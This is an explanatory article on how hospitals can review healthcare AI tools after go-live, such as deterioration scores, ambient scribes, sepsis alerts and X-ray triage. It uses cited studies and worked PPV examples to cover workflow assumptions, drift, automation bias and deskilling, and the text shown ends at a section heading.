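# Checking healthcare AI after launch: workflow change, useful outputs and unnoticed changes

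## Why a healthcare AI tool needs checking after launch

Hospitals and clinics use two broad kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Predictive tools estimate something about a patient, such as the risk of sepsis or the chance that a scan shows a bleed, and turn the estimate into a score, an alert or a place in a queue. Generative tools write text, such as visit notes, replies to patients' messages and summaries of long records. Nearly two-thirds of physicians reported using AI tools in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, according to *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What's next?* (Henry, 2025), an article for the American Medical Association (AMA).

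A hospital normally tests and approves a tool before go-live, the day clinicians start to use it in real care. The tool may then run for years while patients, staff, equipment and the surrounding software change, and sometimes the tool changes too. A standing review is a scheduled, repeated check of a tool in use. At each review, the people responsible for the tool ask the same short list of questions. Following a single output from data to action helps show why these reviews are needed.

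### From vital signs to a bedside huddle

Most healthcare AI tools depend on the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record software, which supplies their data and displays their output. Software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or advice, whether it uses fixed rules or AI, is called clinical decision support. Early warning scores are a common example. Up to 5% of hospitalized patients deteriorate, according to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, and staff caring for many patients at once may miss the first signs.

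In 2021 Stanford Hospital in California began to use one such score, the Epic Deterioration Index, on four general medical units. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. Every 15 minutes the software takes 31 clinical measures from a patient's record and uses a statistical formula to combine them into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk that the patient will need the rapid response team or intensive care, suffer a cardiopulmonary arrest, or die. Stanford set the alert threshold at 65. When a patient's score reached 65, the software automatically alerted both the nurse and the physician, with instructions to meet for a short structured discussion (a huddle) and work through a checklist of possible causes. The nurse and physician then decided what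 to do.

For the alert to lead to action, someone must chart the vital signs on time, and two busy people must both notice the alert and find a moment to talk. The Stanford team's study protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, describes the tool as a system of three parts: the model, the means of delivering its predictions, and the staff workflow that follows. The team designed the system around the fact that nurses spend most of the day on one unit with a mobile computer, while physicians make rounds across many units and read the record on mobile devices. Workflow assumptions are facts like these, about people, timing or resources, that must hold for an output to lead to the intended action.

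The intervention seems to have helped. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score was just below 65 with those who just reached it. They estimated that the alert and huddle cut the share of patients who had an arrest or needed the rapid response team or intensive care by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and they found no significant reduction in deaths. They stress that they measured the whole intervention, not the score alone. If a hospital kept the score but let the huddles lapse, the study would no longer be evidence about that hospital's system.

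### How often the alert is right

Three measures describe how well a threshold sorts patients. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of stable patients whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or later develop the condition the tool flags. The Stanford team tested how well the index predicted emergencies 6 to 18 hours ahead in 6,232 of the hospital's patients. At the threshold of 65, sensitivity and PPV were both about 20%. The table applies those two figures to an imaginary 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate.

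| | Deteriorate | Stay stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and PPV are both 10 out of 50 here, or 20%. Specificity is 910 out of 950, or about 96%, but there are still four false alarms for every true one because stable patients far outnumber the rest. A lower threshold would catch more of the 40 missed patients but cause more false alarms.

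Now suppose the hospital starts sending its sickest patients elsewhere, so that only 25 in 1,000 deteriorate. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the tool flags 5 of those 25 and about 41 of the 975 stable patients, and PPV drops to 11% even though nobody has altered the software. The nurses must now answer about nine alerts to find one deteriorating patient, and they may well begin to override (dismiss or reverse) more of the tool's outputs.

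### From conversation to signed note

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the visit note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes its use in the cardiology department of OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital. The doctor asks for the patient's consent and taps a phone, which serves only as a microphone. When the visit ends, the phone uploads the recording, and 15 to 60 seconds later a draft note appears in the EHR.

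*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the conversions that take place in those seconds. The phone turns sound into numbers. Speech recognition software turns the numbers into a transcript, choosing words that fit both the sound and the patterns in its training data, and may also label each stretch of speech as the doctor's, the patient's or someone else's. A large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely continuations, then rewrites the transcript as a note. Each stage works on the output of the one before, so an early mistake can reach the draft. A scribe built into the record, like OLVG's, has some protection because it can also use the chart. If the patient says only "diuretic", the draft can give the drug and dose on file.

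In one OLVG draft, the heart drug nebivolol became a Dutch phrase meaning that the patient reports no fun. Pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, became the Dutch word for plant care. An attentive reader will catch these errors. A more worrying draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had told the cardiologist about an earlier cancer. Omissions may be the hardest errors to notice, because nothing on the page marks the gap. In a test of five scribe products on simulated visits, cited by Kuhn, omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors.

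The doctor then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and the next clinician to open the chart will probably take the signed text as fact. For a scribe, striking out or rewriting a line counts as an override. The workflow assumption is that the doctor has time to read. Meijer and de Jong write that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and that this habit proved unsafe with AI drafts. They also found that waiting for the draft and checking it lengthened the gap between patients somewhat. If a clinic responded to the scribe by booking more appointments, doctors would have less time to catch its errors. Rushed doctors are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

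### What approval covers

An approval committee judges one version of a tool in one setting, using evidence gathered before launch. Regulators' authorization also applies to a specified use, population, input and operating environment, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*. A model update, a new scanner, a change in disease prevalence or an altered workflow can affect performance, and the tool may then need to be validated again.

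The AMA's example concerns a mortality index, a score that estimates a patient's risk of death, built into an AI tool. Margaret Lozovatsky, the association's chief medical information officer, told Henry that if the index's inputs change, the information that reaches clinicians changes completely, and they go on to make clinical decisions with it. For example, the index might use a blood test, and the laboratory might buy a new analyser that reads slightly higher than the old one. Every patient's estimated risk would rise a little, and some patients would cross a threshold they would have stayed under the month before. The score would still appear in its usual place on the screen, with no error message. The laboratory staff would know about the new machine, but nobody overseeing the index would have considered how it would affect the score. This is an unaccounted-for change, meaning a change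 in data, software, equipment, patients or the model that affects the tool without its overseers having assessed it.

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a tool's inputs or performance after go-live. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a textbook chapter, lists some ordinary causes: an aging patient population, a new referral pattern that alters the mix of cases, or a workflow change that affects how staff record laboratory values. The model keeps producing outputs, so users may notice nothing. Drift also happens in large, established systems. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model in national use at the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell and whose false positives rose over time.

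Some drift is harmless, and a model update may well be an improvement. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones, reviewers need a baseline, a record of how the tool performed, how people used it and what its data looked like at go-live. For a deterioration score, the baseline might include the weekly number of alerts, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the share of alerts that led to a huddle. For an AI scribe, it might include how much of each draft doctors rewrote. A PPV of 11% means little by itself, but if it was 20% at go-live, someone should find out why it fell.

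### The four questions

A standing review comes down to four questions, each aimed at a different kind of failure.

1. Does the workflow the tool was built for still hold? The failure here is a correct output that nobody is in a position to act on. A deterioration alert can be right and still achieve nothing if a new staffing pattern means that the nurse and the physician no longer overlap on the unit.
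2. Are its outputs still useful? Output relevance is whether an output still helps its user make or carry out a decision, and accuracy does not guarantee it. An alert that arrives after the team has already called intensive care is accurate and useless.
3. Has anything changed that nobody accounted for? This question is for cases like the mortality index, where a sensible decision in one department quietly alters a tool in another.
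4. Does user confusion point to a gap? When several nurses ask what a score of 65 obliges them to do, the fault may lie in the training, the display or the tool itself, and their puzzlement may show it before any statistic does.

The questions overlap, which is probably useful. The new laboratory analyser might not come up under the third question, because nobody in the room has heard of it, but it might come up under the fourth, because doctors have started asking why everyone's risk has gone up.

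This set condenses questions that several guides cover at greater length, and it doesn't appear to come from any single publication. The AMA toolkit that Henry summarizes covers output quality, algorithm performance, user satisfaction and changes in clinical guidelines. The AMA's *Get all hands on deck before—and after—implementing health AI* makes department leads responsible for watching how clinicians use AI and adjusting workflows or training. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit organisation, distinguishes between a model's statistical performance, its effect on patients and its adoption by users. *Monitor for value*, from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), covers similar ground and adds daily checks of the incoming data.

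### Approval, monitoring and review

Approval before launch decides whether a tool performs well enough to deploy. The evidence comes from the vendor, published studies and local tests, which may include a silent trial, in which the tool runs on real patients but no clinician sees its outputs. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 25 earlier reviews, places all of this before activation and treats oversight of a live tool as separate work. *Evaluation and Monitoring* describes the question after launch as whether the tool still performs well enough to stay deployed.

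One way to answer the later question is automated statistical monitoring, in which software compares current inputs and outputs with the baseline and raises an alarm when a figure leaves its permitted range. DiMe's recommended minimum includes drift detection and alerts for missing data. Some systems work case by case. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes one that estimates how uncertain a radiology tool is each time it looks for bleeding in the brain, to warn clinicians at the point of care. Automated monitoring is fast and runs continuously, but it covers only what someone has thought to measure. Data feeds will not show that the night doctor now covers two buildings, or that half the nurses believe a score of 65 means a 65% chance of dying.

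A standing review is slower but covers more. A few people meet on a fixed date, look at any monitoring figures, and answer the four questions using both the data and what they know of the ward. One named person, the tool owner, must make sure that the review happens and that someone acts on its findings. If meetings are quarterly, a fault that begins the day after one can continue for three months, so a review is a poor substitute for alarms for a high-risk tool.

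Many hospitals, however, have no alarm to warn them when a tool's performance changes. IHI reports that ready-made software for tracking performance continuously does not yet exist, and that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. El Arab and colleagues found that the reviews they studied consistently recommend monitoring, but that thresholds for action and corrective steps remain weakly standardised. Scribes and other generative tools are even harder to monitor, because positive predictive value (PPV) cannot be calculated for a paragraph of text. IHI's suggestions for these tools include structured review of their output by clinicians.

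## Does the workflow the tool was built for still exist?

The first question in a standing review is whether the people, timings and resources the tool depends on are still in place, because they can fail even when the model works.

### Faster reports, the same wait

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones up the reporting queue. Their trial, LungIMPACT, ran in five English National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts and covered 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. Staff could see the software's markings every day, but the software reordered the queue only on randomly chosen days.

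On days with the reordering, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median wait for a CT scan, the next step towards a diagnosis, was 53 days with or without it. Diagnosis took 44 days with the reordering and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Poor accuracy doesn't explain why diagnosis wasn't clearly faster, since the software marked some abnormality on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer.

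The workflow assumption was that a faster X-ray report would lead to a faster CT scan. Under the national pathway, patients should have a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Of the 2,766 CTs done within two weeks of an X-ray, only 172 were on the same day and 477 within 72 hours. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza said in an announcement from UCLH (2026), the London trust that led the trial. Even if all 13 hours saved had carried through the rest of the pathway, they would have cut a 46-day wait by only about 1%.

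An earlier trial by members of the same team changed the pathway without using AI. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it suggests that patients had been losing time waiting for X-ray reports and CT scans.

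*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews at the LungIMPACT sites. One department had 13 reporting radiographers and already offered same-day CT before the software arrived, so there was little for the software to improve. The software also had little to offer at another site, for the opposite reason. A radiologist there compared same-day scanning to squeezing a balloon, because each urgent CT would delay someone else's.

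### Writing the assumptions down

A reviewer is unlikely to notice that an assumption no longer holds if nobody wrote it down. The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) contains questions for physicians to ask before they adopt a tool, and the answers make a good first draft of a record of these assumptions. The questions cover the intended user and setting, assumptions about clinicians' capacity to use the outputs, whether outputs arrive in real time or in batches, who must review them and act on them, and how staff will manage when the system is down.

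The table shows a possible record for an imaginary tool that ranks the patients on one ward each morning by their risk of deterioration.

| Assumption | Entry at go-live | Test at review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and unit | Adults on Ward A | Usage log, by unit and patient age |
| Who receives the output | Senior doctor and charge nurse | Usage log against the roster |
| When | 6:00, before rounds at 8:00 | Time of list against start of rounds |
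| What they should do | See the five highest-risk patients first | Watch several rounds |
| Time and staff | 10 minutes to go through the list together | Time a sample; check the roster |
| Who checks it | Senior doctor, who may reorder the list | Overrides, and a sample of charts |
| When the tool is down | Night nurse ranks patients with a paper score | Outage log, paper records, a drill |

Entries should be specific enough that a change on the ward could make them false. "Rounds at 8:00" is specific enough, but "Clinicians will use the list to support care" would stay true after almost any change.

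The record should also name whoever can authorise changes to the tool. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 months of AI deployment at a large teaching hospital in Hebei Province, China. The hospital suspended one of its AI pathways until it had clarified who had the authority to update it. No accuracy test would have found this gap in responsibility. Meanwhile, another tool, which questions patients before their consultation, spread to five outpatient departments and handled more than 24,000 interactions. However, Tian and colleagues work at the hospital, and their figures measure how much patients used the second tool, not whether it helped them.

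The record should also include any extra help that arrived with the tool. Woznitza and colleagues discuss a Scottish evaluation of another chest X-ray tool, in which the mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after the hospital introduced the tool. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a staff member to guide patients through the pathway, so nobody can say how much of the modest gain came from the software. If the hospital later cut those posts, the gain might disappear.

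Temporary funding creates the same risk. For *Beyond the pilot phase*, Patil and Stavropoulou (2026) interviewed 18 people from 11 companies that had received public funding to try out AI in the NHS. Interviewees described considerable resistance from hospitals once the hospitals realised what the service would cost them after the funding ended. This is the vendors' account, but a tool owner can easily check when funding for a tool or its support staff runs out.

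### Testing the assumptions

Most of these tests require no access to the model. EHR timestamps show when the software produced an output and when someone first opened it. Rosters show who was due to receive it, though not who turned up, and usage logs show who opened it and from which unit. But staff may open an output without using it, so a reviewer also has to observe them on the ward.

Digital Health Canada, a professional association, recommends observation and user feedback for judging how well a tool fits the workflow. It suggests chart reviews, usage audits and clinicians' own accounts for checking whether staff use the tool for the intended purposes and patients. It considers both checks feasible for organisations with little data, but warns that logs may be incomplete.

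Suppose that a ward's list appears at 6:00 and the team uses it at 8:00 to decide whom to see first. Then rounds move to 5:30 because the surgeons need to start operating earlier. The list now appears 30 minutes after rounds begin, so the team uses yesterday's list, which is 23 and a half hours old, or has none. The model hasn't changed and ranks patients as well as before, so a monthly accuracy report would show no change, even though every list now arrives too late for that day's rounds.

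A reviewer could catch this by subtracting the time of the list from the time of the first note on the round. It is better to report the share of outputs that arrive in time than the average margin, which can mislead. If half the teams move their rounds to 5:30 and half stay at 8:00, a 6:00 list has an average margin of 45 minutes, but it arrives in time for only 50% of teams.

Running the software at 5:00 might solve the timing problem, but if the laboratory reports the morning blood tests at 5:45, the list would have to rely on the previous day's results. Someone would then need to test whether it still ranked patients well. Doing the blood tests earlier would avoid this but would also wake patients earlier.

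### Is there still time to respond?

Staff time should be calculated separately. If a tool sends 24 alerts a day and a nurse spends 10 minutes on each, the alerts take 4 staff hours a day. If a nurse and a physician respond to each alert together, as in Stanford's huddles, the total doubles to 8 staff hours.

The reviewer compares this figure with the time the roster leaves free. Suppose a nurse can answer each alert alone, but the ward loses a post and the nurses have only 2 hours a day left for alerts, which is enough to answer 12 of the 24. At a positive predictive value (PPV) of 20%, about 5 of the 24 alerts concern patients who will deteriorate, and nurses who answered alerts in no particular order would reach only 2 or 3 of those patients. The ward would lose about half of the tool's benefit even though the model's sensitivity had not changed.

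Daily totals can also hide a shortage. If 9 of the 24 alerts arrive between 6:00 and 7:00, they create 90 minutes of work in one hour, perhaps for a single night nurse who is also preparing to hand over to the day shift. The reviewer should therefore repeat the calculation for the busiest hour and for the shift with the fewest staff.

### New protocols, habits and users

A new care protocol may remove the action that a tool's output is meant to trigger, or the patients the tool is meant to find. The NHS is phasing in lung cancer screening in England for high-risk people aged 55 to 74. Among LungIMPACT patients at UCLH, which has an established screening programme, 0.38% were diagnosed with lung cancer, compared with about 0.7% in Leicester, which had no programme. Woznitza and colleagues could not determine whether screening affected what the X-rays found. If screening does find many cancers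 first, an X-ray tool will produce more false alarms for each cancer it detects, and reviewers should expect this wherever screening begins.

Documentation habits can change without announcement. Stanford's deterioration score updates every 15 minutes, but it uses only the numbers staff have entered. If nurses on a busy ward start writing vital signs on paper and typing them in at the end of the shift, a blood pressure taken at 2:00 might not reach the score until 6:30. Where the EHR stores both the time of measurement and the time of entry, the reviewer can compare the usual gap between them with the baseline.

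Successful tools also tend to spread to new patients and users. A primary care clinic might take a score trained on older adults with several chronic diseases and apply it to younger patients. The AMA guide warns that this can bias risk estimates, so that clinicians overlook complications or send help to the wrong people. New users can be as much of a problem, because they may have missed the training on how to use the tool.

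Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied an NHS programme to introduce chest-imaging AI in 66 trusts. Staff at one site realised they could not restrict the tool to trained users, because the diagnostic system did not set access for each individual. They decided to keep a formal training log, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

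Usage logs are the simplest way to find out whether a tool has spread beyond the settings where it was launched. If 150 of a month's 1,000 views come from a maternity ward that is not in the go-live record, that use is either a useful extension or a misuse. In both cases, the ward needs its own record of assumptions, and someone has to check whether the tool works for patients there.

### When checking becomes approving

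The tool itself causes some workflow changes. Hospitals commonly rely on a clinician to check each output, but this check can become less thorough without anyone deciding to drop it. At first the clinician examines every output, but nearly all are right, so checking begins to seem like a waste of time. Managers may schedule more patients in that time, and automation bias makes the clinician less likely to question the outputs. Eventually the clinician approves outputs after barely a glance, while the written procedure still describes a full human review.

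Accountability can make this worse. Stavropoulou and colleagues report that radiographers tended to go along with the software's flags even when they suspected a false positive, because they were still responsible for the decision and agreeing seemed more cautious. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, makes a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). An expert who overrules the AI and is wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel less risky. Interviews and expert opinion can show that this pressure exists, but not how often clinicians give in to it.

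One safeguard is to require readers to finish their own assessment of a scan before they look at the AI's. The programme that Ramsay and colleagues studied had this rule, but their research ended before they could observe everyday use, so it is unclear how well readers followed it. If the system records when a reader saves a report and when the same reader opens the AI output, a reviewer can count how often the report came first.

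Signing speed can also show whether doctors still read what the tool writes. A 600-word draft note takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a doctor who signs it after 15 seconds has not read it all. A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking its output.

An independent sample can separate the two explanations. Suppose clinicians override 10 of 1,000 outputs, and a colleague who has not seen their decisions examines 100 of the 990 they approved and finds 5 errors. That suggests about 50 errors among all the approved outputs. If the 10 overrides were correct, the tool made about 60 errors and the routine check caught one in six. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, and the true error rate among the approved outputs could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even at 2%,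 the clinicians would have missed about 20 errors, twice as many as they caught.

The reviewer should also sample overrides, because disagreeing with a tool doesn't prove that the reader checked carefully. In LungIMPACT, 53 patients with lung cancer had X-rays that the software marked as abnormal but the human reader reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the software and the reader both found an abnormality. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by readers in such cases, but they want a detailed review.

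### Can staff still manage without it?

Human checks and plans for outages are worth little if people can no longer do the task without the AI. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

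Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The team compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the tool in place. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

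Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the tool arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). An association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. On days with AI the rate was 25.3%. Comparing only AI days with AI-free days would have suggested that the tool raised detection by about 3 points, although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Avoiding that mistake requires a baseline from before go-live.

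There are serious objections to reading this as a loss of skill. The study was observational, and the centres' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, said that fatigue or haste could explain the drop, and questioned whether doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. The doctors may just have changed their habits.

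Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects detection. She also thinks differences between the two patient groups probably remained after adjustment. And the number of advanced adenomas per examination, arguably the most important ones, hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

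| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group showed a significant change between the first phase and the last. But some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

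The two studies also differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. That would reassure a hospital that plans to retire a tool, but an unexpected outage is much more like the Polish doctors' days without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in the Polish study, and treats it as an early signal. That seems right, and it is reason enough for hospitals to measure how doctors perform without AI.

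Hospitals can schedule some sessions without the tool and compare the results with the baseline, if this is safe for patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital needs roughly 800 examinations in each period, so one doctor's quarterly figures are too few to detect it reliably.

Outage plans are easier to test. A tool that works 99% of the time is still unavailable for about 88 hours a year. The reviewer can pick a few of those hours from the system log and find out what staff did. If the plan requires the night nurse to rank patients with a paper score, the records from a night outage should contain paper scores. If the tool has never failed, staff need a drill, especially on a ward where the newer nurses have never worked without it.

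## Are the outputs still useful?

Even when an output reaches the right person at the right time, it is useful only if it is correct often enough to be worth checking, comes early enough to matter, tells the user something new, and leads to an action that helps the patient. Most accuracy reports cover only correctness, and even then they can obscure the figure that clinicians notice most.

### A good ranking and mostly wrong flags

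IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital after discharge. The data science team judged it by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model met the usual standard, but the oversight committee then asked how often the high-risk flags were correct and learned that most were wrong. IHI doesn't give the figures, but points out that a team that gets ten alerts in a week and sees only one or two of those patients return will soon ignore the alerts.

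The AUC did not reveal the problem because it is calculated by comparing pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, regardless of how common the outcome is. On a ward, patients with the outcome are usually much rarer than patients without it, and the rarer they are, the lower the positive predictive value (PPV).

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition it looks for. The tool flags 80 of those 100 and mistakenly flags 90 of the other 900. A few years later, better prevention has cut the number of cases to 40. The tool now flags 32 of the 40, and 96 of the other 960.

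| | 100 cases | 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 32 |
| False alerts | 90 | 96 |
| All alerts | 170 | 128 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 8 |
| PPV | 47% | 25% |
| Alerts reviewed per true case | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Staff now review about four alerts for each true case instead of two, though nobody has touched the model and its AUC may be exactly what it was. The total number of alerts has gone down, so a chart of alert volume would look like good news. The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, is:

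PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In real hospitals, a model can have a higher AUC but a lower PPV at one site than at another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and used the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases at each. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and a PPV of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of 0.85 but a PPV of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely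 copy another hospital's threshold.

### What counts as one correct alert

PPV also depends on what the reviewer counts. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) distinguishes between whether a patient ever crossed the alert threshold and whether a particular alarm was right. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, Wong and colleagues found that 25% of the patients who ever crossed the threshold developed sepsis. When they counted each score above the threshold separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, PPV was 4%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives the number of false alerts per true one as (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, which works out to three by the per-patient count and more than 20 by the per-score count. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts its staff receive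 by silencing repeats for eight hours, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate.

Measured performance also depends on how the condition is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the same version silently at the nine acute care hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system. The AUC was highest, at 0.94, under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, but PPV under that definition was only 6.8%. More than twice as many patients met Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, and PPV under it was 11.4%.

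A hospital should therefore set the unit, time window and definition at go-live and keep them the same. Otherwise, a new analyst who extracts the data slightly differently could make a stable tool appear to have failed or hide a real failure.

### Alerts that come after the treatment

Sepsis alerts are also the best-documented case of outputs that are correct but late. The early findings concern the first version of the Epic model, released in 2018, and are now of historical interest. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes an external test in which that version had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations.

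In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined how much of the model's accuracy came from scores it produced after clinicians had begun to act. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

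| Scores counted | AUC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria. Earlier scores rest on less data, so some decline was to be expected, but such a steep one suggests that the model's scores largely reflected doctors' existing suspicions, as recorded in their orders. Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that data from after clinicians suspect sepsis can make a model look strong without showing that it would help them.

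In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found much the same in two Houston emergency departments. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, performs better, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' data. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system. Dutta and colleagues' results were more mixed. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC held up when they counted only scores from before orders for cultures and intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before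 the first lactate test. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so a reviewer should start by finding out which version the hospital uses.

Even a long lead time can mislead if the reviewer measures it against the formal definition of sepsis, because clinicians may start treatment before the patient meets that definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, so a warning two hours before that point might come five hours too late to inform the decision. Warnings can also come too early. According to *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, an alarm more than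 12 hours before onset is unlikely to prompt any specific treatment.

A reviewer can account for late alerts by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first order that suggests staff already suspected the condition. Suppose that 50 of the 80 true alerts in the earlier example came after such an order. Only the other 30 would have given staff new information. Staff reviewed 170 alerts in total, which is about two for each true alert but nearly six for each new case.

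### Correct but not relevant

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston about pop-up alerts. Fifteen were clinicians who receive the alerts. They complained of alerts that were technically accurate but irrelevant to the patient. One described patients whose records list an opioid allergy because the drug once made them itch, a common side effect. Every new opioid order for these patients then triggers a warning. Interviewees often mentioned sepsis alerts as unhelpful, and one clinician said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

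The interviews date from 2023 and 2024, and only 4 of about 444 clinicians responded to the first email. Colleagues suggested the other 11 as people who might be interested, so the sample probably leans towards those with strong views. Still, no accuracy report would have found the itching problem, because that alert is correct every time by the software's rules.

### An alert that leads to a test

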